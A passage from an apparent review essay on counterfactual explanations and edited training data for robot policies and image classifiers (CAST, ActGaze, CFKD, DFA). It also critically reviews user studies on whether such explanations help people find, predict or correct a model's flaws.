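Counterfactuals can also become training data without asking people about them. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from recordings of robots and have a vision-language model suggest what else the robot could have done at the same moment. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the model might suggest turning left toward a door. The model also translates the suggestion into a simple command such as "turn left", and a small policy trained on such commands produces the movement. The training data then contain several instructions for one image, each with its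 own movement.

Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much the instruction tells the policy about the action once it has seen the image:

I(action; instruction | image) ≥ H(command | image) − H(command | instruction, image).

I is mutual information and H is again entropy. If an image always comes with the same command, the right-hand side is zero and the policy can ignore the instruction. If each of three instructions determines a different command ("left", "right" or "forward") and the three are equally common, the right-hand side is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

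Eleven people checked samples of the labels and judged about 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. Some of the generated movements would probably have caused a collision. Training on the data still raised the success rate by 27 percentage points across 27 real navigation tasks, roughly doubling it. The success rate also doubled for a robot arm that had to choose between several objects.

CAST changes the instruction and the movement but generates no new images. Glossop and colleagues expect counterfactual images to help, but they worry about visual consistency and about errors that build up in generated video. The lack of such images may be one reason the robot coped badly with people. When someone walked in front of it, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40%, often because the robot avoided the person and then failed to return to its task.

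Like CAG, *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scene with the instruction hidden as its counterfactual, so it doesn't generate images. But it combines the movement with the instruction and the movement without it (the vision-only movement) differently. It splits the movement with the instruction into a part along the vision-only movement and a part at right angles to it, then adds twice the second part to the original movement. In the earlier example, the gripper would move 6 cm to the right and 6 cm forward. The pull toward the familiar object remains, but it makes up less of the movement. CofactVLA also suppresses patterns in the network's internal features that are stronger when the instruction is hidden.

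On a real robot arm, CofactVLA succeeded in 75.8% of trials in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 23.5% for π0.5, the model it builds on. The simulated results are less informative. On the standard LIBERO tasks, where the familiar scene and the instruction agree, CofactVLA scored 98.5% and a version using CAG's formula scored 97.5%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the camera angle and lighting, CofactVLA scored 69.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative. That comparison leaves out π0.5, so it doesn't show how much the method itself contributed.

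Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, do edit the images, but only by hiding parts of them. Their program masks a whole camera view or blurs a small region S, then measures how much worse the policy predicts the demonstrated movement:

relevance of S = error with S hidden − error with the full image.

A separate network learns to predict which regions are relevant, and further training pushes the policy's attention toward them. On four precise tasks, such as inserting a hose into an opening 0.4 mm wider than the hose, the average success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5%, with 50 trials per task. The policy's attention to regions that people had marked as important also rose, from 16.3% to 35.7%. Strong changes in lighting remained a problem, with each version succeeding in 11 of 20 trials.

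ActGaze measures what the policy uses, which may not be what the policy should use. Suppose the policy finds a socket partly by its distance from a red mat that appeared in every demonstration. Blurring the mat increases the error, so ActGaze marks the mat as relevant and trains the policy to pay more attention to it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the initial policy's biases and that repeating it may not remove them.

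### Adding edited scenes to the training data

A more direct way to stop a policy from relying on a mat is to train it on copies of the demonstrations with different mats. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with whole videos. An image editor changes the background or lighting in the first frame from the main camera. A video model then applies the new look to every frame from every camera, guided by the outlines in the original video so that the robot's movements stay the same.

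On a real robot, π0 trained only on real data picked up a toy in 5% of trials against a new background. Adding edited videos to the training data raised its success rate to 85%. Each condition had only 20 trials, but such a big difference is unlikely to be chance.

Adding more edited data did not always help. In a separate test on folding clothes, Tong and colleagues scored how much the edited videos reduced errors in predicted movements under new visual conditions, and lowered the score if errors grew under familiar ones. The score was 56 with one edited video per real one, 60 with two, 37 with three, 54 with four and 42 with five. Because the scores rose and fell unevenly, some of the variation may come from the training runs themselves. Errors under familiar conditions were higher at every ratio than with real data alone. Tong and colleagues warn that visual errors and impossible movements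 in generated videos can become new spurious features, which is the problem the videos are meant to correct.

### Someone still decides what should matter

Even perfect edits would depend on a decision about which differences to ignore. Tong and colleagues change a demonstration's background but keep its movements, which teaches the policy that the background never matters. *Augmentron* (2026), which edits robot recordings from several cameras, uses task annotations and the robot's shape to mark the regions that must not change. In CAST, a vision-language model determines which instructions call for different movements, and ActGaze uses what the demonstrators did as the standard.

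These decisions are often sensible, but they can be wrong for a particular owner. If the instruction is to put the cup on the blue mat, the mat's colour matters, and a policy trained on recoloured mats with unchanged movements has wrongly learned to ignore it. RoboART treats a person close to the table as a distraction, so a policy that carries on as usual gets a good result, but an owner with small children might want the robot to stop.

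## What people learn from counterfactuals

A person's answer to a counterfactual query depends on how well they understand what the counterfactual shows. Researchers have tested whether people can spot a policy's flaws, predict its behaviour, and correct it. The owner of the household robot might notice that it keeps dropping glass mugs. To predict its behaviour, the owner would also have to know whether it will drop a clear plastic cup. To correct it, the owner has to know that the material should make no difference, or how the gripper should move instead. People can have one of these abilities without the others, so an improvement in one is only weak evidence of an improvement in the rest.

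Few studies have examined what people learn from counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that only a handful of papers had tested counterfactuals for images on users.

### Finding the agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues first checked whether their generated game frames looked real. Thirty people with no expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The gap of almost one point between real frames and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but that lack of significance is poor evidence that the two look equally real when the gap is so large.

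In a second study, 60 people tried to work out which of two Space Invaders agents had a faulty sensor. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the other agent. Olson and colleagues chose this flaw because others were too easy to notice. An agent that couldn't see bullets, for instance, spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.

Participants watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then saw ten explanations for each agent, each showing the original frame, a changed frame and a version with the differences highlighted. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states, and the other half saw the nearest recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. For each explanation, all participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and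 said again which agent they thought was faulty.

| Explanations | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in the first group named the exact flaw before seeing the explanations. Someone who guessed both the agent and the flaw at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so people learned very little from the recorded frames.

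The study has several weaknesses. Everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from having more time to think. Extra time can't explain all of it, because the second group had the same extra time and did worse. To show each method at its best, Olson and colleagues chose the most distant target action for the generated states but the closest match for the recorded frames. This makes it harder to attribute the difference between the groups to the methods themselves. The flawed agent also had the stronger generator setting, which may have made it more obvious that the ship never moved.

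Olson and colleagues also contradict themselves about the recorded frames. They write in one passage that both kinds of explanation made people significantly better at finding the flawed agent, but in their table, correct answers in the group shown recorded frames fell from 19 to 14 out of 30. The fall was not significant (p = 0.14), so the most cautious reading is that the recorded frames didn't help.

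The difference between 27 and 14 correct answers is still large, so counterfactual states probably did help people find this flaw. But the clue was that the ship never moved, whereas a counterfactual query is about what changed. Participants also knew that one agent was faulty and had only four possible flaws to choose from, information that a robot's owner would usually lack.

All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 whose answers did not improve. A program therefore can't rely on people to notice when an explanation has not informed them.

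### Recognising an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with the three Ms Pacman agents described earlier, which had learned to chase blue ghosts, eat power pills or stay alive. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They got a point for an agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. One group saw only the original frames. The other two could also move a slider that gradually turned each frame into a counterfactual state, made by Olson and colleagues' method for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other.

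Participants scored an average of 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both alternatives, but its users still failed to recognise almost half of the strategies.

Some of this advantage may come from how participants were excluded. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual, wrote nonsense or finished much too quickly. They kept all 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, 28 in the group with the older method and 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group. Inattentive people in the group without counterfactuals couldn't be excluded for not looking at them, so the 23 may have been more careful on average than the 30.

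The score for the older method is surprising, because its frames led these agents to take the target action only slightly more often than chance. Huber and colleagues had expected such frames to mislead people, so they tested whether people did better without them. This one-sided test gave p = 0.953, because people did better with the frames. They conclude that even these counterfactuals improved understanding, but that is too strong, since a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 and the benefit may be due to chance.

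If the result is real, it is probably because participants only had to identify which objects matter to an agent in general. A frame in which the ghosts have moved can draw a person's attention to ghosts even if the agent would have acted the same way, so the person can reach a correct conclusion from a false example. A counterfactual query needs a true example, because the program will use the person's answer to change how the policy responds to that particular difference. If the ghosts' positions didn't affect the action, the program has nothing to correct when the person answers that they shouldn't have mattered.

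Participants also had to choose between pairs of agents, first to score as many points as possible and then to survive as long as possible. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Similarly, an owner might understand how a robot loads the dishwasher without knowing whether that will break the glasses.

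The counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied, either. After the first task, participants without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with the older method rated it at 3.20. The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents best but was no more satisfied than the others. Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated frames.

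### Learning to label birds

Counterfactuals can also help people make the same distinctions as a classifier. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) used their region-swapping method to teach 26 graduate students to tell bird species apart. Each session covered two species, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. When students chose the wrong species in training, one group learned only that they were wrong, another saw a saliency map, and a third saw which regions of two photographs would have to be swapped to change the classifier's decision. Students had no help during the test.

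Students averaged 71.1% on the test with no explanation, 74.3% with saliency maps and 78.8% with counterfactuals. The evidence for a real difference is weak, since Goyal and colleagues were only 87% confident that counterfactuals were better than no explanation and 51% confident that they were better than saliency maps. All the students were studying machine learning. Nine other people, who knew nothing about it, averaged 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals.

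A larger experiment in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) used 155 pairs of species and 25 online workers. The researchers blurred everything outside the highlighted regions so that people could learn only from the explanation. *SCOUT* (2020) had darkened the rest of the photograph for the same reason. People labelled 76.7% of the test photographs correctly when the regions were chosen by Goyal and colleagues' method, and 80.5% when they were chosen by a newer method designed to compare the same body part in both birds.

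The researchers then selected photographs on which the newer method was much better at matching body parts. People scored 82.1% with the newer method and 64.3% with the older one, where random guessing would give 50%. This selection favours the newer method, but the result also shows how much the choice of regions matters. People learn little from an explanation that compares one bird's head with another bird's legs.

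In these experiments the classifier was mostly right and more accurate than the learners. To correct a model, people have to know the right answer where the model is wrong. If the classifier had relied on the branches behind the birds, people would have learned from the same highlighting to look at branches. People who learn easily from a model's explanations may also be quick to adopt its mistakes, as Tešić and Hahn's participants seem to have done with the office plant.

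### Predicting what a robot will do

Olson and colleagues decided against asking people to predict an agent's next action. Earlier research had found that people sometimes did worse than random guessing, even with explanations, because agents can succeed at a game in ways that make no sense to a human player. Prediction is easier in simple worlds where a robot always takes the best route according to a few fixed rewards.

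Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a robot could teach people its policy through demonstrations. The counterfactual is the route that the person expects the robot to take. A program estimates this route to choose the next demonstration, but doesn't show it to the person as an explanation.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for crossing mud. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, so a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. The viewer might then expect the robot to take four extra steps to avoid a larger area of mud. The robot would instead go straight through, because it would lose more points on the detour than in the mud. This is a useful second demonstration because it contradicts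 the viewer's expectation and shows that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four steps.

The program keeps track of the reward weights that fit what the person has seen so far. It samples some of these weights and works out which route a person who believed in them would expect. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most remaining weights. The researchers' earlier method compared the robot's route with routes that differed by a single action, which may not be ones that anyone would expect.

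Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people, who watched demonstrations in three grid games and then predicted the robot's route in 18 new scenes.

| How the program chose demonstrations | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| By estimating what the person expected | 83% | 44% |
| By changing single actions | 90% | 37% |

Overall, the methods did not differ significantly, and people found the new one more mentally demanding. Surprising demonstrations seem to have helped people learn subtle trade-offs but left them with a weaker grasp of the basics. People were less confident about the harder tests, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong.

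Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suggest in a follow-up, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, that the earlier lessons moved on too quickly. They tested some participants after each lesson, showed the right route to anyone who made a mistake, and added demonstrations and tests until that person got it right. They then measured how much reward the robot would lose by following each person's predicted route. The average loss was 0.24 for participants tested after each lesson and 0.42 for those who saw only demonstrations, a reduction of 43%. Both groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests in total, so the improvement didn't come from longer lessons. Most of it came from the harder of the two games.

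The people who learned more didn't rate their own understanding any higher. A program that uses counterfactual queries could therefore check understanding better with a short test than by asking people whether they have understood. For example, before using the owner's answer about the mug, it could have the owner predict what the robot will do with another glass object.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used common wrong answers from the follow-up study as teaching material. One group of participants predicted the robot's route as before, and a second group also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and then corrected it. The third group's task was close to what people do in a counterfactual query, except that they corrected the route to match the robot's policy rather than their own wishes.

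The study included 39 people, 30 of whom returned for a second test about a day later. The results did not support any of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests while the first group got slightly worse, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention. But the differences were far from statistically significant, and only 8 to 12 people in each group took the second test. People whose explanations mostly weighed rewards and costs generally predicted the robot's behavior best, though they may have been better at the task to begin with.

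### Correcting a failure

Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether ACTER, their method for finding counterfactual sequences, helps people correct a policy's mistakes. They showed 60 people ten car crashes on a simulated highway. For each crash, half of the participants saw an alternative sequence of actions that would have prevented it. The others saw which action the car should have changed, but not what it should have done instead. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations. They had to identify the action to change and choose a better one.

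| Explanations during training | Identified the action | Prevented the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sequence | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| Only the action to change | 42.2% | 18.5% |

The counterfactual sequences made no difference to performance. Yet the people who saw them rated their explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the car's behaviour. Greater confidence without better performance is bad for teaching, because people may give a program wrong corrections without hesitation.

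Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex, since people had to connect several actions and states with a later crash. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether either kind helped. The test was also stricter than a counterfactual query, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, whereas an owner answering a query can look at the explanation of that particular failure. The result is therefore better evidence that people don't learn general rules for correction from ten examples than that they can't judge a single example in front of them.

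ACTER is designed to favor small changes, partly to spare the user effort. But people don't always prefer the smallest change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers to imagine that a bank had rejected their loan application. For each of 20 applications, they chose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. They chose the set that kept the application closer to the original only 63.81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

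That figure doesn't apply to counterfactuals in general, because Choudhury and colleagues selected pairs for which two measures of distance gave conflicting results. The first was an ordinary distance, scaled by each feature's range. The second also multiplied each change by a weight for how difficult the researchers thought it would be to make. Many participants disagreed with these weights. One would rather have moved from a private company to a government job than borrowed less money.

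In a second study, the researchers interviewed 41 people twice. They used each person's choices in the first interview to estimate how difficult that person found each kind of change. In the second interview, people chose between a counterfactual that was closest by the ordinary distance and one that was closer when changes were weighted by these estimates. They preferred the latter in 80.2% of cases. They also had limits beyond which they would reject a change. One person refused any option that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

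These participants were choosing changes they would have to make themselves, so effort mattered to them. An owner who corrects a robot doesn't have to carry out the new actions, but may still have strong preferences among them. A passenger might prefer that a car avoid a crash by braking early, even if changing lanes late would alter fewer of its actions. A program that offers only the smallest correction would not detect this preference.

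## Correcting an image classifier by judging its counterfactuals

An image classifier is easier to correct than a driving policy because a picture usually has one right label. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "blond" and a slightly changed version "not blond". If the person in the changed version still has blond hair, that picture is a new training example with a known label. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) fixes classifiers this way, with a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) In earlier methods, people marked up saliency maps.

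### What a saliency map can't show

In explanatory interactive learning, a program shows a person an image, the predicted label and an explanation, and the person can correct the label or the explanation. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) added the case where the label is right but the explanation is wrong. In an example from *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), the user marks the snow in a picture of a husky as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, then trains on copies of the picture with the same label but something else in place of the snow. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski and colleagues, 2020) also describes an alternative, which penalises the classifier during training for relying on the marked regions.

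A saliency map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not what it responded to there. Bender and colleagues had this problem with follicles, the structures in the ovary that contain egg cells. Toxicity tests on rats require someone to count "primordial" follicles, which have one ring of cells around the egg, and "growing" ones, which have more. Heatmaps suggested that a model with high test accuracy wasn't counting rings, but didn't show what it did instead. Counterfactuals turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by making it bigger.

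This comparison isn't quite fair, because the heatmaps explained a model that finds follicles in a whole slide, while the counterfactuals explained a separate classifier trained on single follicles with their surroundings blacked out. The two models may have relied on different features, and blacking out the surroundings may have made size easier for the classifier to use.

Heatmaps still leave out information about what a classifier relies on. A colour cast affects every pixel, so if a classifier relies on one, its heatmap marks the whole image. If a heatmap highlights a watermark, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier responds to a bold watermark or a faint one. A heatmap also can't highlight a feature that is absent from the image, but a counterfactual can add it.

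### A blond woman becomes a blond man

CFKD starts with a trained classifier and repeats five steps:

1. The program takes a training image and generates a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to another class.
2. It shows both images to a teacher, who may be a person or another program.
3. The teacher says whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, the program adds the changed image to the training data under its original label.
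5. After a batch of such judgments, the program retrains the classifier and generates new counterfactuals from it.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hair colour. Suppose the training data contain 490 blond women, 490 men with other hair colours, 10 blond men and 10 women with other hair colours. A classifier that uses only a person's sex is right 98% of the time. When the program generates a version of a blond woman that the classifier would call "not blond", the result may be a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the picture is added to the training data with the label "blond". If every image in the two large groups produced one such counterfactual, the exceptions would slightly outnumber the typical cases, and sex would no longer predict the label.

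The counterfactual has to be well inside the other class, because a picture right on the border would hardly change the classifier. In 2023, Bender and colleagues continued each search until the classifier's confidence in the new class reached 80%.

They also added the counterfactuals that the teacher accepted, under the new label. Later versions discard these because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, accepted counterfactuals usually belong to groups that are already large. That is true if a blond woman becomes a dark-haired man. But if only her hair changes, the result is a dark-haired woman, and discarding the picture wastes a useful example.

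The teacher doesn't need to know which change flipped the label. This partly solves the problem of generators that make extra changes, such as removing makeup when changing a person's sex. The new label is correct whatever happened to the makeup, and the classifier got the picture wrong.

This mistake may mean that the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, but adversarial noise or a badly drawn face could also change the classifier's label without changing the teacher's. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which applies CFKD to data where one class is rare, draws the stronger conclusion that the classifier must rely on a spurious correlation.

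### Feedback accuracy

Researchers normally set aside some labelled images as validation data to decide which version of a model to keep. Here those images come from the same collection as the training data, so a classifier that relies only on sex would score about 98% on them too. Bender and colleagues instead generate counterfactuals from the validation images and measure feedback accuracy, the share that the teacher accepts. The classifier that relies only on sex would score close to zero, because its counterfactuals don't change the hair, and the score rises as the classifier starts to rely on hair.

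In one of the 2023 experiments, the brightness of a photograph perfectly predicted whether the person was blond. As CFKD corrected the classifier, accuracy on balanced test images and feedback accuracy both rose, while validation accuracy fell. In another experiment, on images of colorectal tissue, feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not. These results are encouraging, but feedback accuracy only measures how often the teacher agrees with the changes that the explainer happens to find.

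### Results on five datasets

In 2025, Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks, each with a known spurious feature:

- **Square:** judge the brightness of a small square, where the background brightness is spurious.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile, where the opacity of a watermark is spurious.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair, where the person's sex is spurious.
- **Camelyon17:** find tumours in tissue images, where the colours typical of each hospital are spurious.
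- **Follicles:** tell growing follicles from primordial ones, where size is spurious.

For the first four, they used 1,000 images, and the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of them. They measured average group accuracy, the mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. A classifier that relies entirely on the spurious feature scores 50%.

The four main competing methods require information about which images contain the spurious feature. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer of the network on equal numbers of images from each group. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.

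| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 53.0% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 73.3% |

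CFKD performed best on every dataset except Camelyon17. As a control, the researchers trained on random variations of the images generated by the same diffusion model, but this made no difference on three of the five datasets. CFKD also worked on Square and Smiling when the spurious feature matched the class in every training image. The other methods can't handle that case because they need at least a few images that break the pattern.

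Bender and colleagues point out that they gave the competing methods perfect group labels, which people rarely have in practice. But CFKD had a bigger advantage, because its teacher in these tests was an oracle, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. The 2023 paper says that anyone who had such data should simply train the classifier on it. The table therefore shows what CFKD can do with an excellent teacher that doesn't get tired.

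Delzer and Bender, who both worked on the 2025 paper, later compared the methods in nine settings. CFKD was best in six. On the follicles, DFR's 82.7% was close to CFKD's 83.9%, and the test set had only about 150 images. CFKD did not improve the classifier in a version of Camelyon17 where the healthy tissue came equally from two hospitals and almost all the tumours came from one of them. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR raised the average to 81.8%.

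The competing methods were also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Except in the follicle data, the validation set had only two images from each rare group, so a single image could change the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and choosing the best version of a model was partly luck.

### How much people actually judged

In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the program made four counterfactuals for each of about 1,000 images, and the oracle judged all of them. A person doing the same would have to make about 4,000 judgments.

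The clearest case of human teaching is the 2023 follicle experiment, in which the researchers themselves judged three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. Afterwards, the counterfactuals changed the rings of cells instead of the size. The experiment had no unbiased test set, so the evidence consists of example pictures. In the experiment with brightness and blond hair, a human teacher did about as well as the oracle.

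To save labour in the same experiment, a program arranged the counterfactuals on a map, with similar changes close together, and the person drew boxes around groups of bad ones. This also worked about as well as the oracle, but it depends on the program placing different kinds of change in different parts of the map.

In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared four kinds of teacher on Square, using a weaker spurious correlation than the one in the table. The oracle did best, but a person also improved the classifier, as did a program that rejected a counterfactual if more of the change lay outside a mask of the relevant region than inside it. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance, so the benefit came from the answers and not just from the extra images. But judging the brightness of a square takes no expertise, and a mask can't separate features that occupy the same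 pixels, such as a follicle's size and its rings.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reduces the number of judgments further. Its explainer, DiDAE, changes an image along one direction at a time in a network's internal representation. Each direction corresponds to a feature such as hair colour or sex. A person judges each direction once, from a collage of examples. On Square, this worked as well as having an oracle judge every image. On Blond, it removed 20.9% of the remaining error, compared with 32.7% for the oracle. In both cases the researchers had used labels to find the directions, so DiDAE was given the features to vary.

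DiDAE can also search for spurious features that nobody has labelled. It found that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars relied on views down a railway track. The paper's first author marked this direction as spurious, and retraining raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the test images included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and classifying one more of these freight cars correctly would raise the average by about 0.9 points.

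### When the explainer misses the shortcut

A teacher can reject only what the explainer shows. In 2025, Bender and colleagues repeated three of their tests with other explainers, including the diffusion methods ACE and DiME. Their usual explainer, SCE, makes several counterfactuals of each image and prevents later ones from repeating an earlier change.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | With SCE | With FastDiME | With DiME | With ACE |
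|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 55.3% |

ACE matched SCE on Smiling but did not improve the classifier on Square. One likely reason is that ACE penalises the total amount of change. Changing the small watermark in a Smiling image incurs only a small penalty, but changing the background of a Square image incurs a large one because the background covers most of the picture. An explainer that changes the small square instead will satisfy the teacher, and the classifier will go on using the background. On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME made the classifier worse.

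These explainers don't always fail this way. In the DiDAE paper's tests on Square, DiME removed 69% of the remaining error on average, and ACE's results varied enormously between runs. SCE also did poorly on faces. It often flipped the label by painting masks and textures over them, and on Blond it removed only 23.4% of the remaining error, compared with an average of 35.5% for DiDAE.

### When the teacher is wrong

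Bender and colleagues wrote in 2023 that CFKD should in principle be as tolerant of wrong answers as ordinary training is of wrong labels. That is plausible for occasional mistakes, but the random teacher doesn't test it, because half of its answers are wrong.

Systematic mistakes are more worrying, and their effect depends on whether the teacher wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts a picture. If a teacher wrongly rejects a picture of a dark-haired woman, the program adds it to the training data as "blond", which teaches the classifier something false. If a teacher wrongly accepts an enlarged primordial follicle as a growing one, the later versions of CFKD discard the picture and don't correct the classifier's fault, while the 2023 version trains on the picture and makes the fault worse.

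The second mistake is likely if the teacher also judges follicles by size, or has started to do so after seeing many of the classifier's counterfactuals. Feedback accuracy would then be high, because the teacher and the classifier agree. Checking the teacher's answers would require a second expert or some images with reliable labels. Even that wouldn't be enough to check the answers of a robot's owner, which can depend on what the owner wants.

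## Asking a robot's user whether a change should matter

The teacher of an image classifier can correct it by giving a changed picture the right label. A robot needs the right movement instead, and that movement may depend on what its owner wants. Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), the framework in which Peng and colleagues use the glass mug as their example, therefore collects two things from the owner: one demonstration and the answer to one counterfactual query. It works as follows:

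1. The robot tries to fetch the glass mug and crashes, and the owner reports a failure.
2. The owner demonstrates once how to fetch the glass mug.
3. A program edits the starting scene in various ways and runs the policy in each version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the owner did, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one.
4. The program shows the owner the failed run and the successful run with the ceramic mug, and asks whether the material should matter.
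5. If the owner says no, the program copies the demonstration with mugs of every other material, but with the same movements.
6. The program fine-tunes the policy, which means that it continues the policy's training, on the demonstration and the copies. The robot then tries again.

Peng and colleagues call the successful run in step 4 a counterfactual demonstration. The run shows what the policy would do in the edited scene, and no person demonstrates it. The idea comes from the counterfactual states of Olson and colleagues, where the researchers chose the target action. In DFA, the owner's demonstration instead sets the target for the whole run.

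A policy can fail because of a state shift (unfamiliar scenes), a reward shift (a user with different wishes) or both, and neither the user nor the program can identify the cause beforehand. A concept is task-irrelevant if changing it leaves the behaviour the user wants the same, and task-relevant otherwise. The program can detect by itself that a concept such as material affects the policy, but only the user can say whether it should.

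### Searching for the fewest changes

The program describes a scene as a list of concepts, with one value for each concept of each object, such as "glass" for the mug's material. Zeros mean that the object is absent. A state editor changes values in the list and draws the matching image. Let s be the scene in which the robot failed and s′ an edited version. Let a(t) be the user's action at step t, and a′(t) the policy's action at step t when it starts from s′. The program looks for the s′ that minimises

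number of concepts with different values in s and s′, subject to |a′(t) − a(t)| < ε at every step t,

where ε is a small tolerance. This has the same form as Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual, but the distance is a count of concepts and the target is a whole demonstration.

Suppose that fetching the mug takes three steps, in which the owner moves the robot's arm forward by 10, 10 and 5 cm, and that the tolerance is 1 cm. With invented numbers, the search might go like this:

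| Edited scene | Concepts changed | Policy's movements (cm) | Largest difference (cm) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (glass mug) | 0 | 10, 4, 0 | 6 | No |
| Coffee table removed | 1 | 10, 6, 1 | 4 | No |
| Ceramic mug | 1 | 10, 9.5, 5.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ceramic mug, coffee table removed | 2 | 10, 10, 5 | 0 | Yes |

The program would show the owner the ceramic mug. Removing the table as well gives a closer match, but takes an extra change. Every counterfactual from this search is valid in the sense that the program has run the policy and checked the result. The methods for Atari games mostly don't do this.

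The matching condition is strict. If the owner goes around the left of the table and the policy would go around the right, their movements differ at many steps even though both reach the mug, and the search rejects the ceramic mug. Peng and colleagues mention that a program could compare whole trajectories instead. The formula can also score two edits equally. If the policy would have succeeded with either a ceramic mug or a blue glass one, the program could ask about the material or the colour.

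The search also takes more computation as the number of concepts grows, because Peng and colleagues try the possible edits one after another. In VIMA, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects on a table, an object can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. Each object has 28 + 80 = 108 single changes, which makes 216 for two objects. If none of them works, the search moves on to the 16,144 ways to change two concepts at once. Two objects have (29 × 81)² = 5,517,801 possible combinations of shape and colour, even without added distractors.

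Testing the edits is manageable in VIMA because one action is an entire pick-and-place movement, so each test is short. For a robot that acts from camera images, a program would have to generate new images as the robot moved, as the video systems described earlier do. If each edit took a minute to test, the 216 single changes would take 3.6 hours and the double changes another 11 days.

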